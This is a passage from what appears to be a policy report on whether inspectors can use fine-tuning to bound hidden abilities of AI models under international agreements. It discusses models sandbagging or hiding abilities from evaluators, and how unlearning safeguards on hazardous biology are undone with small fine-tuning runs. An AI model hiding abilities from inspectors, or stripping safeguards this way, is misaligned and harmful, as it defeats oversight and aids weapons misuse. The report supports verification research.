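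This result weakens OpenAI's reason for leaving self-improvement out of its test. Kimi K2.5 had also been trained on a great deal of code before Cursor began, and its score on some programming tasks still rose substantially. However, Cursor's run was much larger, relative to the base model, than any Wallace and colleagues envisaged for their attacker, and it included further pretraining, which they did not try.

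Cursor's further training probably did more than bring out abilities Kimi K2.5 already had. During reinforcement learning, Cursor tracked both the average score and the best of several attempts, and both kept rising. If the training had only made the model more reliable at things it could already do sometimes, the best score should have stayed roughly level while the average caught up. Cursor concludes that the model was finding correct solutions it could not reach before, at least within the number of attempts allowed. An inspector would not see such gains in the original model's better attempts.

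Cursor then trained the same base model further to make Composer 2.5. It says that 85% of the total compute went on additional training and reinforcement learning, which is about 5.7 times the base model's compute and 1.9 times the compute used for Composer 2's further training. The score on SWE-bench Multilingual rose from 73.7% to 79.8%, according to The Decoder's *Cursor's Composer 2.5 matches Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5 benchmarks*. That would be a gain of about 22 points for every tenfold increase in further-training compute if compute were the only cause. Other changes almost certainly contributed, because Cursor also used 25 times as many synthetic tasks and credits harder training environments and new learning methods. An inspector can't ignore these changes, because a model's owner can make all of them at once.

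### An invented example of the gap

Suppose that scores on the biology questions rise by 5 points for every tenfold increase in training compute. The number is invented, and so is the assumption that the trend is a straight line. The inspector has 1,000 GPU-hours, about what eight chips could do in six days, and the owner has 1,000,000. The owner's advantage is then

*missed points = 5 × log₁₀(1,000,000 / 1,000) = 15*

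If Friday's score is 70, the owner could reach 85, above the agreed threshold of 80. If it is 60, the owner would reach only 75. The inspector would miss 6 points if each tenfold increase in the fine-tuning budget added 2 points, and 30 points if it added 10.

A budget of 1,000,000 GPU-hours is less than half of what gpt-oss-120b took to train. Cursor expects to use a cluster equivalent to a million H100 chips for its next model, and that cluster could supply the whole budget in an hour.

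An agreement could lower its threshold to allow for the gap. If both states accept the slope and the two budgets, the inspector can require a Friday score below 65 instead of 80. That threshold depends on the slope, which the inspector would have to measure. Three runs, of 10, 100 and 1,000 GPU-hours, would be enough, and the two smaller ones add only 11% to the compute used by the largest.

The measurement would be very noisy. On 100 questions, a score near 50% has a standard error of 5 points. If the three errors are independent, extending the fitted line to 1,000,000 GPU-hours gives a standard error of about 14 points, nearly as large as the gap itself. With 1,000 questions per run, that standard error falls to just under 5 points. These figures include only the error from sampling questions. Niyigaba and colleagues found that runs differing only in their random seed can also end far apart,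 and repeating each run several times would take more of the week.

Real curves may not be straight either. When fine-tuning recovers a hidden ability, the curve tends to rise steeply at first, and an inspector who extends that rise to the owner's budget will overestimate what the owner can reach. With reinforcement learning, the curve can instead stay flat until the model finds a good answer, then rise quickly. The inspector could not tell from the three small runs which case applies.

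### When a plateau can be trusted

If the score stops rising, an inspector may want to treat it as the most the model can do. Wei and colleagues recommend that evaluators keep raising the number and length of attempts until the score levels off, and that they show it has. This is good advice, but it is easy to conclude wrongly that a score has leveled off.

In the invented example, going from 500 to 1,000 GPU-hours adds only 1.5 points. A test of 100 questions has an error of 5 points, too large to detect that gain, so the curve would look flat while an owner still had 15 points to gain. Progress that depends on the logarithm of compute nearly always looks flat towards the end when plotted against time. To claim a plateau, the inspector should compare budgets that differ by tenfold steps. With three such runs, distinguishing a slope of 5 points per step from no slope by a margin of three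 standard errors takes about 450 questions per run, even if there is no variation between repeated runs.

The single-problem run by Wang and colleagues had a flat stretch of this kind. The score rose by less than a point between steps 60 and 500, then by nearly four more points by step 1,860. With 500 test questions, the error on each score is about 2 points, so the later rise might partly be noise.

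The training data may also cause a plateau. *Composition-RL* (2026) describes a small model that had trained by reinforcement learning on 12,000 mathematics problems. Further training on harder problems, made by combining the original ones, raised its AIME 2024 score by another 9.7 points, and an even harder set added a further 2 points on average across the tests. These gains did not depend on new subject matter. An inspector whose score has levelled off can try harder versions of the same training problems before drawing conclusions about the model.

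A score may also stop rising because of the method used. When Wei and colleagues let their hacking model take more steps per attempt, the score rose until 40 steps but was no higher at 80. The model often got stuck repeating the same command, and long attempts filled the amount of text it could take in at once. More steps could not fix either problem. On tasks that can be restarted from scratch, rewriting the instructions still raised the score.

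A test can also be too hard to show progress. Every model scored zero on OpenAI's cyber ranges when given no hints, so a model could improve a great deal at the individual steps and still score zero. Partial credit for completed steps would help show such progress.

Before relying on a plateau, an inspector should run the same procedure on a positive control, a model known to have a hidden ability of the same kind. If the control's score rises and then levels off near its known best score, the procedure can at least bring out that kind of ability. If the control's score also stays flat, the procedure has failed to bring out an ability known to be present, so the plateau in the inspected model is not evidence of what that model can do.

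The hacking result for gpt-oss-120b meets more of these conditions than most. The researchers had a large budget and good reasons to be thorough, and reinforcement learning, supervised fine-tuning and better scaffolding all scored within a few points of each other. This agreement makes it unlikely that one of the methods had failed. But Wallace and colleagues attribute most of the remaining failures to weak general skills, such as managing time, using tools and not giving up too early. Training on 264 hacking puzzles was unlikely to improve those skills much, whereas an owner's next round of general training might.

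## Whether an inspector can match the owner's data, expertise and methods

OpenAI tested gpt-oss-120b with the training software, specialist data and staff it uses to build its own models. An inspector with the same number of chips would have had none of these. For a test to give an upper bound, Redwood Research requires the testers to be at least as capable as the people they stand in for. An inspector therefore needs to know what the owner has besides chips, and how much of it can be bought.

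### Demonstrations and the people who write them

An inspector can get many demonstrations by paying specialists to write them. Suppose a specialist needs four hours to write and check one good answer to a biology question. Ten specialists would then write 100 answers in a 40-hour week. If the hidden ability behaves like those in the password-locked models, which often came back after a single demonstration, 100 answers are plenty. An owner who wants to teach the model something new could hire 100 specialists for 2,000 hours each, and they would write 50,000 answers in a year.

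The inspector's specialists can also write their answers before the inspection starts, so the one-week limit matters little. But the inspector can't buy demonstrations from an unlocked version of the same model, and those may suit the model best.

Specialists are harder to hire for more sensitive subjects. OpenAI worked with Gryphon Scientific, a biosecurity consultancy, on a training set about tacit knowledge. Wallace and colleagues note that building some of their biology data probably took more expertise than a novice has. Many biologists have that much expertise. Very few people have designed a nuclear weapon, and their governments forbid them to discuss it. An inspector from a state without a weapons programme can't hire them, and the nuclear states would not want it to. An inspector from a nuclear-armed state may already employ some of them, and could then know more about the subject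 than a private company that owns the model.

### Training environments and time

For reinforcement learning, the inspector needs a training environment, the software in which the model attempts a task, uses tools and receives a score. Owners usually have the environments in which the model learned. OpenAI, for instance, reused the browsing data it had made for Deep Research, its web research tool. An inspector can pay for a substitute where the raw material is public, as it is for hacking puzzles, but the substitute may suit the model less well. That is probably part of why Cursor measured lower scores for Kimi K2.5 than Moonshot did. An inspector would probably have the same disadvantage as Cursor unless the owner lent it the original software.

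The real test of a laboratory biology protocol is an experiment. An owner with a laboratory could run the model's protocols, score them by whether they worked, and train the model on those scores. If an experiment takes three weeks, an inspector with only one week can't do this, however large the budget.

The inspector can build environments and rehearse the whole procedure on a public model before the visit. This would have helped the blue team that ran out of time to train on Oak's hacking exercises. Some work, such as finding a suitable learning rate or diagnosing failed answers, has to wait until the inspector has the model. Extra chips let the inspector try many settings at once, but each new idea tends to depend on the last result. If one round of training and reading the results takes a day, the inspector gets five rounds in a working week, while an owner gets about 250 in a year.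 Money does little to speed this up, so a longer visit helps more. The 20 business days in the European code of practice would allow 20 rounds.

### The recipe and unpublished methods

The owner also knows which data it trained the model on, what it rewarded, and which subjects it left out. OpenAI, for example, cut several biology data sets by about half in gpt-oss-120b's original training. Someone who knows that has a good idea of what to put back. Only the owner can supply this information, and it has reasons not to. Charnock and colleagues point out that details of training data, internal test results and safeguards help evaluators find blind spots, but could also reveal design choices for competitors to steal.

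The owner might also supply false information. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) describes more than 20 mechanisms for checking that large-scale AI work follows rules on models, data and code. One reason it gives for such checks is that a state may want to know a model's training history as well as its behaviour, for instance whether someone removed its safeguards by fine-tuning or the safeguards never worked. Records of that history would also show an inspector which tasks the model had practised.

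The hardest thing for an inspector to match is the owner's unpublished methods. Wallace and colleagues published only an outline of OpenAI's methods. They thought the outline gave attackers little help, and it gives inspectors equally little. Hiring former employees would bring in some of the missing knowledge, but that knowledge would go out of date as the owner's staff found better methods. Even a perfect inspection can't account for methods not yet discovered, so it bounds only what today's methods can achieve.

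The owner's engineers could run the elicitation while inspectors watch. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) suggests something close to this, with international inspectors observing evaluations alongside the main researchers, as an improvement on letting developers report their own results. The engineers would know better than anyone how to train the model, but they would be working to prove their own state's declaration false. An observer can check that a training run took place, but noticing that the engineers chose a poor reward or a slightly low learning rate takes nearly the same expertise that the inspector was missing.

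The 2025 proposal also requires proof that the elicitation was good enough even if the developer or the model was sandbagging. It says such proof "may be impossible for sufficiently advanced AI systems".

### The secrecy problem

The best demonstrations of a weapons-related ability are sensitive, and if the inspector trains the model on the owner's machines, the owner may be able to read those demonstrations. In the biology example, a state that had declared its model harmless could end the week with 100 expert answers about a dangerous protocol and a trained copy of the model that can produce more. The test questions are sensitive too, because they show which steps the inspector's experts think are difficult.

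Reinforcement learning lets the inspector withhold written answers, but it still leaks information to the owner. If the inspector keeps the answer key and returns only a right-or-wrong mark for each attempt, a run of 32,000 attempts discloses at most 32,000 bits, about as much as 16 demonstrations of 1,000 tokens at 2 bits per token. However, the owner can also see the attempts, and so learns from each mark whether one of the model's own ideas is correct. For a weapons programme choosing between three designs, a single mark could be more useful than a textbook.

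If the owner hands over the weights instead, the demonstrations stay secret, but the model might leak. At one byte per weight, a model with a trillion weights takes up about one terabyte and fits on a portable drive. More limited access can also expose secrets. Charnock and colleagues cite research showing that a model's token probabilities can reveal parts of its architecture, and they warn that evaluators who work for several companies may unintentionally carry know-how from one to another.

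In *Verification for International AI Governance*, Harack, Trager and colleagues (2025) call this the transparency-security trade-off, in which a state believes that the openness it needs to prove compliance makes it less secure. They consider it the central political challenge for some of the agreements they examine. The table compares four ways to arrange a fine-tuning inspection.

| Arrangement | What the owner could learn | What the inspector could take | Main cost |
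|---|---|---|---|
| Train on the owner's machines | Demonstrations and questions | Little beyond the scores | The inspector has to trust the machines |
| Hand over the weights | Little | The whole model | The owner can't undo a theft |
| Train on harmless tasks, on the owner's machines | Harmless examples | Little beyond the scores | Training may miss a narrow ability |
| Train on jointly controlled machines | Agreed results | Agreed results | Years of work, and runs that are hard to debug |

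### Harmless stand-in tasks

An inspector can train the model on a task that resembles the dangerous one but reveals no dangerous information. Most of the biology tests in OpenAI's study were tasks like this. The safety-trained model refused often on only one of the four main tests, which asked about making a biological threat. OpenAI's data for debugging protocols is a good example to follow, because whoever plants a mistake in a protocol already knows the right answer, so no weapons expert has to write it.

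Training on the stand-in task may not carry over to the ability in dispute, as happened with Oak. The inspector can measure this risk without telling the owner anything. It takes a public model, locks it so that it underperforms only on the sensitive protocol, trains it on the stand-in task and checks whether the protocol score recovers. If the score recovers in only 3 of 20 such controls, the stand-in has a miss rate of about 85%, and a failed run with it is almost no evidence that the owner's model lacks the ability. Even if the controls go well, applying their result to the owner's model assumes that it would hide the ability in a similar way.

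The inspector can train the model on stand-in tasks, but the final test has to include questions about the protocol itself. These questions reveal less than worked answers would, so the inspector could ask them in a short session on a machine that they bring and take away again. But that machine would have to hold the model's weights, so the owner would again have to worry about theft.

An inspector who can't avoid using a real demonstration could draw on the one-demonstration results and use a single worked answer about a step that textbooks already describe. This would work only if that step is similar enough to the hidden ones.

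### What the US nuclear agency shared with Anthropic

The best-documented case of a state using secret weapons knowledge to test an AI model is Anthropic's work with the National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA), the US Department of Energy agency responsible for nuclear weapons. According to Axios' *Anthropic, feds test whether AI will share sensitive nuke info* (2024), NNSA specialists had been red-teaming Claude 3 Sonnet since April 2024, trying to make it give dangerous answers. Anthropic believed this was the first time a frontier model had been used in a top-secret environment. There, the specialists could ask questions they could not have sent to an ordinary commercial service.

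After a year of this, the agency gave Anthropic a list of signs that distinguish worrying conversations about nuclear weapons from harmless ones about energy, medicine or policy. Anthropic's *Nuclear safeguards for AI* says the agency wrote the list at a classification level that allowed it to be shared. Anthropic used it to build a classifier, a program that labels conversations. Anthropic's *Developing nuclear safeguards for AI through public-private partnership* reports 96% accuracy in preliminary testing. According to FedScoop's *Anthropic developing a new tool to detect concerning AI talk*, Anthropic made more than 300 artificial prompts to validate the classifier, and the agency checked its verdicts on test prompts.

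The agency's experts kept their detailed knowledge and handed over a less sensitive product of it, a list of warning signs. An inspector could take the same approach, but such a list has limited use in fine-tuning. It helps a classifier recognise that a conversation is about weapons design, but not judge whether the design would work. If an inspector rewarded a model for triggering the classifier, the model would probably learn to talk about weapons without getting better at designing them. Fine-tuning on demonstrations would require the correct answers, which the agency could not share.

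The two sides also trusted each other more than rival states would. Anthropic was working with its own government, which had little reason to steal the model. It is very unlikely that a Chinese laboratory would let its weights run inside a classified American facility, or that the NNSA would take its questions to a data centre in Beijing.

### Machines that neither side controls alone

The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, the research group behind the report by Harack and colleagues, says an ideal scheme would show one party that the other is following the rules while both keep their most important secrets. For AI work in data centres, the report mainly suggests that states install special-purpose verification hardware there and build a separate data centre, checked by both sides, for computations that have to stay private.

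A fine-tuning inspection based on this idea would work roughly as follows. Both states examine the chips and the code. The owner loads its weights and the inspector loads its demonstrations and questions, all in encrypted form. The machines train a copy of the model, test it, release only the scores the two states have agreed on, and erase everything else. Neither side sees the other's secrets, so the inspector can use its best demonstrations.

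Some of the pieces would also solve problems in ordinary inspections. Harack and colleagues write that verified hardware could prove which model is answering, that only identified models have ever entered memory, and that nobody has made extra copies of the exchanges. An inspector could then be sure of testing the declared model, and both sides could be sure that the trained copy is gone. The report discusses these proofs for models answering questions. A training run would need similar proofs and would presumably be harder to check, because it involves more computation and data.

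Harack and colleagues think compliance with rules on data-centre computations can't be verified today, but would be verifiable after five years of serious effort. An earlier proposal, *Verification methods for international AI agreements* (2024), leaves tamper-proof, privacy-preserving hardware to future research. Among existing tools, secure enclaves (protected areas of a computer whose contents even its operator can't read) require all parties to be online at once, according to Charnock and colleagues. Zero-knowledge proofs, which show that a computation was done correctly without revealing its inputs, are probably still too inefficient for very large computations.

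Fine-tuning a larger model takes more chips. The blue team needed eight to train models of about 70 billion weights on a single demonstration. At that ratio, a trillion-weight model would need more than 100, all in a facility where both states have examined every chip.

A sealed machine would also make the inspector worse at elicitation. Researchers improve a training run by reading what the model wrote. Wei and colleagues saw their hacking model repeating the same command, which explained why longer attempts had stopped helping. An inspector who receives only a score of 20 would not know whether the model refused, rambled or lost track of the task after the first step. The two states could let a few inspectors read the answers inside the building and take no notes out, but the inspectors would still remember what they had read.

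Harack and colleagues also discuss delaying checks by an agreed period, because a state's secrets lose value with time. For fine-tuning, an owner might reveal last year's training recipe but not this year's. That would help an inspector test an older model but would help little with the newest one, which is usually the one in dispute.

### What outside evaluators may do now

In a review from early 2026, Charnock and colleagues found that outside evaluators are often limited to sending prompts and reading outputs, sometimes including the model's written reasoning, and that they get only days to do it.

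The European code of practice asks companies to give outside inspectors "appropriate" access, which can mean best practice, the state of the art, or something more innovative. Charnock and colleagues interpret query-only access with minimal information as best practice, and full access that includes custom fine-tuning as innovative. A company could therefore plausibly claim to comply without letting anyone outside train its model.

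Companies have security reasons for the limits. Charnock and colleagues note that an evaluator who can fine-tune a model and study its safety filters learns which dangerous abilities it has and how to get around its defences. They warn that a leak of this knowledge would help attackers, but argue that companies could manage the risk with measures common in other industries, such as temporary accounts, logs of every operation, staff screening and supervised reading rooms. Those measures seem adequate against carelessness or a single dishonest evaluator, but offer much less protection against a rival state's intelligence service, which a company under inspection has to assume is interested.

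METR, a non-profit that tests AI models, reviewed OpenAI's method for gpt-oss-120b but did no training itself. It published a summary of its recommendations and OpenAI's responses in October 2025, and has since reviewed Anthropic's own report on the risk of sabotage by Claude Opus 4.6. A reviewer like this benefits from the owner's unpublished methods without having to learn them, but the review depends on the owner wanting an honest answer.

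In September 2026 Anthropic and OpenAI pledged to let outside evaluators work inside the companies. It is unclear whether those evaluators may order training runs or only watch and ask questions. This matters because an evaluator who could ask the company's engineers to fine-tune a model with the company's own tools would have most of what an outside inspector lacks.

Inspectors need no permission to fine-tune open-weight models. In July 2026, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) compared two recent Chinese ones, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, with leading closed models on hacking tasks. *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* reports that the two open models performed about as well as closed models released 4 to 7 months earlier. The models got five attempts at each of 70 short tasks, and AISI also ran them ten times on a simulated 32-step attack on a company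 network. AISI reports no fine-tuning. It says it "didn't pursue specific elicitation or optimisations" and that its setup probably slightly underestimates what the open models can do.

The word "slightly" is plausible, because OpenAI's much larger effort on gpt-oss-120b barely changed its hacking scores, and five attempts per task already capture some of the gain from repeated tries. But AISI did not measure the shortfall. On the simulated network, GLM-5.2 kept pace with Claude Opus 4.6 up to step 11 and then stalled. AISI says it can't tell from such results whether a model lacks the hacking skill for the next step or the ability to keep a long plan going. One way to find out would be to fine-tune the model on long, harmless planning tasks, since getting past step 11 afterwards would show that it already had the hacking skill.

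AISI and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) later tested another Chinese model, Kimi K3. The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* describes a test of how far the model could get in exploiting 41 flaws in Chrome's JavaScript engine. Kimi K3 did better than GLM-5.2 but much worse than the leading American models, and its safeguards did not stop it from helping with attacks.

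Open weights remove half of the secrecy problem. AISI or CAISI could train such a model for months on their own classified computers, using the best demonstrations their governments have, without the owner learning anything. This would close most of the gaps in data and time, but not those in training recipe and unpublished methods. An owner may also keep a stronger version that it never releases, and a treaty would probably be about that version.

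### The US–China talks in late 2026

The United States and China are the two states most likely to need such inspections, and they have agreed on much less. After their September summit, they planned a channel for warning each other about serious AI incidents. In VOA's October article *US, China plan AI incident channel*, experts said they expected incident notification but not technical cooperation. Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations, a former National Security Council official, thought the summit's limited results might already be close to the most the relationship would allow. Paul Triolo, a consultant on Chinese technology policy, said even an incident channel would last only if the two sides found a way to protect sensitive information.

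The US Treasury Secretary, Scott Bessent, went a little further on November 10, saying that the two governments expected to "exchange best practices for evaluating and testing advanced models before their release", according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). Nine days later, at a summit of Asia-Pacific leaders in Shenzhen, President Trump said that the United States opposed "any form of globalist regulation" of AI, as The Daily Jagran's *Trump Claims US Leads In 'Superintelligence', Xi Advocates 'AI For All'* (2026) reports. After the meeting, Bessent stressed that the two presidents had agreed that humans should always take part in military decisions that use AI, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). In the same interview, he called the American lead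 the best defence against "dangerous" Chinese models. Trump and Xi are due to meet again in Miami in mid-December.

None of these reported commitments lets either state query the other's unreleased models, let alone train them. The two states could still narrow the gap in methods by telling each other how they elicit abilities from their own models. Each side's inspectors would then start from a better procedure, and neither state would have to open a data centre. However, an owner who knows exactly how the inspector will train its model can prepare the model for that training.

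## Fine-tuning models known to have had knowledge removed

A password-locked model is known to have the ability it hides, but an inspector also needs to know how fine-tuning affects a model that has little or none of the ability being tested. To study this, researchers have removed knowledge of a subject, usually hazardous biology, from a model and then tried to train it back in. They know what they removed and usually keep a copy of the original model for comparison, so they can tell how much of the knowledge fine-tuning restored.

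### Two ways to remove knowledge

Unlearning starts from a finished model. The developer collects a "forget" set of texts on the unwanted subject and a "retain" set of other texts, and trains the model to do badly on the forget set while keeping its performance on the retain set. The simplest version, gradient difference, tries to make this quantity as small as possible:

*loss on the retain set − β × loss on the forget set*

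Here *β* sets how strongly the training pushes against the unwanted subject. Other methods, including circuit-breaking, scramble the model's internal signals on that subject. All of these methods start with weights that hold the knowledge, and none guarantees its removal.

With filtering, the developer deletes documents on the subject before the main training run, then trains a model from scratch on the rest. This is expensive and requires deciding in advance which subjects to exclude. A filtered model has no hidden knowledge of the subject unless it can infer it from texts that got past the filter.

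An owner could truthfully report that its model scores 20 on the biology questions after using either method, but models made by the two methods look very different after a little fine-tuning.

### Unlearning undone in a few steps

Che, Casper and colleagues (2025), in *Model Tampering Attacks Enable More Rigorous Evaluations of LLM Capabilities*, applied eight unlearning methods to Llama 3 8B Instruct to remove knowledge of hazardous biology. They saved eight versions from each method at different points in training and added one publicly released model, for a total of 65. They then tried to restore the knowledge with five kinds of prompting attack and six attacks that change the model's activations or weights, including fine-tuning. They tested the models on the biology questions in WMDP, where guessing scores 25%.

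The table shows the most successful version of some of the methods. RMU disturbs the model's activations on hazardous text, ELM trains the model to imitate a model that doesn't know the subject, and TAR is designed specifically to withstand fine-tuning. The last column reports a general test of long written answers.

| Model | WMDP biology, no attack (%) | Best prompting attack (%) | Best attack on activations or weights (%) | Written answers (out of 10) |
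|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 70 | 75 | 71 | 7.8 |
| RMU | 26 | 34 | 57 | 6.8 |
| ELM | 24 | 38 | 71 | 7.6 |
| Circuit-breaking | 26 | 28 | 66 | 7.6 |
| TAR | 28 | 29 | 36 | 1.2 |

Prompting recovered little, so an inspector who relied on it would have thought that the circuit-breaking model knew almost nothing about the subject, even though the model could still score 66%.

Che and colleagues say that all their fine-tuning took at most 16 steps and 128 examples, although their appendix also lists runs of 50 steps on 400 examples. Both are very small amounts of training. A single update on 64 passages from non-hazardous biology papers raised the score by more than 25 points for six of the eight methods. One update on harmless text is very unlikely to have taught a model hazardous biology, so the knowledge must still have been in the weights. Deeb and Roger reached the same conclusion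 about unlearning with their test on unrelated facts. Training on related material recovered the knowledge here but failed on Oak, the model in the blind test that hid only its hacking skill, perhaps because unlearning had suppressed a whole subject.

Che and colleagues also tested whether fine-tuning could stand in for prompting attacks not yet invented. This matters for an agreement about *L*, the best score with any reasonable prompt. The better of two fine-tuning runs, one LoRA and one full, did at least as well as the best of the five prompting attacks on 64 of the 65 models. The UK AI Security Institute then supplied a private prompting attack that most of the team could not see, and fine-tuning matched or beat it on 60 of the 65.

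For an inspector, this is about the most encouraging result in the literature, but 60 out of 65 does not mean a miss rate of 8% for models in general. All 65 came from the same Llama model, and most were snapshots of the same few training runs. The original model in the table, which had nothing suppressed, reached 75% under the best prompting attack but only 71% when its activations or weights were changed, so an inspector should report whichever score is higher.

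Fine-tuning on hazardous biology worked better as an upper bound on the success of prompting attacks than as a prediction of it. Milder interventions, such as deleting the least important weights or training on Wikipedia text, tracked the success of the private attack more closely. But gains on WMDP from any of these methods did little to predict a model's results on the institute's own biology evaluation, beyond the general correlation between scores on the two tests. So an upper bound that an inspector finds with one set of biology questions may not hold for another.

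### Filtered models and 10,000 steps

O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025), in *Deep Ignorance*, trained several models with 6.9 billion weights from scratch, each on 550 billion tokens. For some of the models, they first removed every document containing two or more terms from a list of hazardous-biology vocabulary, which cut about 8% of the documents in the main training data. The filtered models did about as well on general tests as a model trained on unfiltered data.

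The researchers then fine-tuned the models on biology papers close to the removed subject, for up to 10,000 steps and 305 million tokens. They did two full fine-tuning runs and two LoRA runs. The filtered models were substantially resistant throughout, and O'Brien and colleagues report a more than tenfold improvement over the best unlearning methods.

They also fine-tuned the models on Wikipedia text, which contains almost nothing on the subject. The circuit-breaking models quickly regained their hazardous knowledge, but the filtered ones did not improve. An inspector could copy this experiment cheaply and without showing the owner anything sensitive. A sharp rise in the disputed score after unrelated training suggests that something was suppressing it. A flat score is less informative, as Oak showed.

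How much a model appears to know depends heavily on the test questions. O'Brien and colleagues found that always choosing the longest answer scores 46% on WMDP biology, so a model can score above chance without knowing any biology. They dropped every question that three other models could answer from the options alone, which left 868 questions. They also ran a version that never shows the model the options together and instead compares the probabilities it assigns to each answer. Filtered models scored at chance on that version.

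The researchers added deliberately false biology documents to the last part of the main training, hoping to make filtered models harder to teach. The models' scores on hazardous biology often went up instead. The researchers suspect that biology-flavoured text, even when false, helped the models exploit shortcuts in the questions. If so, an inspector who trains a model on wrong answers as a control can interpret a rise in its score only if the test has no such shortcuts.

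Filtering also did not stop the models from using the missing facts when they were given them. The filtered models did well on an open-book test of 1,000 questions, each supplied with the abstract of a paper containing the answer. Adding circuit-breaking stopped them from using the abstracts, but no combination of defences held up when the models were fine-tuned and then given the open-book test.

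Greenblatt and colleagues count a capability as supplied by the prompt if the prompt contains the answer, so a filtered model that needs such a prompt still lacks the capability. A state that owns the documents would probably not care whether the capability comes from the model or the prompt. If a declaration says that a model cannot give expert help, the two states should agree on whether the model may use a library or a search engine during the test.

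### How much resistance 10,000 steps represents

O'Brien and colleagues argue that 10,000 steps is not a lot, because anyone who can run 100 steps has the GPUs, code and expertise to run a few thousand more. Their fine-tuning runs took about 17 hours on two GPUs, or 34 GPU-hours, which is 2.5% of what an inspector with eight GPUs has in a week.

A follow-up by Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues (2026), *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models*, estimates that reversing the filter would cost less than $100, assuming one run of about ten GPU-hours at $5 an hour. But it treats 10,000 steps as the point at which the lost performance returns, whereas O'Brien and colleagues report it as an amount of training that the models withstood. If the models had not recovered by then, the real cost is higher, though perhaps not by much, since a run ten times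 as long would cost about $500 at the same rate.

Training data is harder to obtain than computing time. Making the WMDP data sets and tests cost more than $200,000, and O'Brien and colleagues expect genuinely dangerous material to be even harder to assemble. They suggest that getting good training data may become an attacker's main obstacle. An inspector would face the same obstacle unless their government already has the material.

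In *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, Rathi and Radford (2026) removed medical knowledge from text models and measured how much fine-tuning on medical text the models needed to match an unfiltered one. At 1.8 billion weights, a model trained without the medical documents needed 1.5 times as many tokens as a model unlearned with RMU, and a model trained with individual medical tokens removed needed 13 times as many. The factor of ten in *Deep Ignorance* may therefore depend on the subject, the filter and the measure of recovery. The recovery curves matched the earlier work on hidden abilities more closely. The unlearned model's loss dropped steeply almost at once, while the filtered models improved gradually.

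Slow recovery during fine-tuning may not mean that the knowledge is missing. *Removing Information Content Does Not Certify Tamper Resistance in Open-Weight Models* (2026) re-examined the models released with *Deep Ignorance* and found that the speed of recovery depended partly on how the weights represent the model's calculations numerically, not only on what had been filtered out of the training data. Changing that representation could reverse the order in which two of the models recovered, even though the data and outputs stayed the same. The paper limits this conclusion to its own runs and budget, and the results may differ when all the weights are trained.

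### Models of genomes and proteins

Biological sequence models are trained on DNA or protein sequences instead of text. Evo 2 is an open-weight genome model. To make misuse harder, its developers left the genomes of viruses that infect eukaryotes (the group that includes animals, plants and fungi) out of its training data. Most viral sequences are labelled by virus, so the developers could define what to exclude more precisely than a filter for hazardous text can.

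Wei, Che and colleagues (2025), in *Best Practices for Biorisk Evaluations on Open-Weight Bio-Foundation Models*, tested how well this worked on the 7-billion-weight version of Evo 2. They fine-tuned it on some viruses and measured its perplexity (how badly it predicts a sequence) on others. After 50 steps, or 0.72 GPU-hours, its perplexity on a held-out species closely related to the viruses used for fine-tuning fell to the level of harmless DNA it had seen in its main training.

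Fine-tuning restored much less of the missing knowledge when the test held out a whole genus, the next group up from a species. In one family of viruses, 1,000 steps cut the perplexity by about 20%, but it stayed above the level for harmless DNA. In another, 2,000 steps made no significant difference. An inspector who had tried only the second case would have reported that small runs do not restore the missing knowledge, while one who had tried only the related species would have reported that they do.

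In another test, the model ranked mutations by their effect, and the researchers compared its ranking with laboratory measurements. A correlation of 0 means no agreement and 1 means perfect agreement. Fine-tuning for 2,000 steps, or about 29 GPU-hours, raised the average correlation from 0.034 to 0.164, close to that of an unfiltered protein model. Without changing the original model's weights, the researchers then fitted a linear formula to its internal activations, using 5,600 measured mutations. This reached a correlation of 0.159 on a closely related set of questions.

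Wei and colleagues infer that the model had already encoded relevant knowledge despite the filter. That is plausible, but much of the 0.159 correlation may come from the labelled mutations themselves, because the same procedure did about two-thirds as well on Llama 3.1 8B, a text model not trained on DNA data. The correlation is also weak, and the researchers say that the model's abilities are not readily exploitable.

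In a 2025 study by James Black and colleagues, fine-tuning Evo 2 on the viral genomes excluded from its training data improved some of its abilities. Maiwald and colleagues, in another 2025 study, point out that Evo 2 has no unfiltered version, so nobody knows how well it would have done if those viruses had been included. To make that comparison in other models, they trained protein models of five sizes, from 8 million to 3 billion weights, with and without viral proteins. Filtering lowered performance on viral proteins but mostly preserved performance on other proteins. Fine-tuning on the removed families then restored almost all of the lost performance. For the largest model, the most expensive recovery took 12 to 20 GPU-hours and cost $47 to $79.

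Training on permitted data also restored some of the lost ability. Fine-tuning a filtered model on laboratory measurements of non-viral proteins raised its correlation on viral proteins from 0.141 to 0.214. After the same training, the unfiltered model scored 0.091 higher than the filtered one. Without the unfiltered model for comparison, an observer could have mistaken 0.214 for a full recovery.

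The two follow-ups found opposite trends as models grow. Rathi and Radford found that larger text models needed less fine-tuning to recover, as a share of their original training compute. Maiwald and colleagues found that larger protein models needed a larger share of their original training tokens to recover their ability to predict missing parts of a sequence. The largest models in both studies were hundreds of times smaller than a model with a trillion weights. It is therefore unclear what share of the original training would be needed to undo a filter on a model that two states might argue about.

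### The dispute over tamper-resistant safeguards

Some researchers try to build safeguards that survive fine-tuning. Tamirisa, Bharathi and colleagues introduced TAR, the method in the last row of the table above, in *Tamper-Resistant Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs* (August 2024). They called it the first method robust to the rigorous attacks they considered.

Later that year, Xiangyu Qi and colleagues retested TAR in *On Evaluating the Durability of Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs*. The safeguard failed when they changed training settings that practitioners routinely adjust. O'Brien and colleagues, who decided against using TAR in their own study, cite this retest and the one by Che and colleagues as evidence that TAR resisted fine-tuning poorly and damaged the model's fluency and other abilities.

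The results of the re-tests differed in places. In the runs by Che and colleagues, TAR was the only one of the eight methods that mostly held up against fine-tuning. They did not count this as a success, because the model scored 1.2 out of 10 for its written answers and could barely hold a conversation. Their runs were also very short. The original claim may well have been accurate for the attacks that Tamirisa and colleagues tried, but it was a poor guide to what other people could do with the model.

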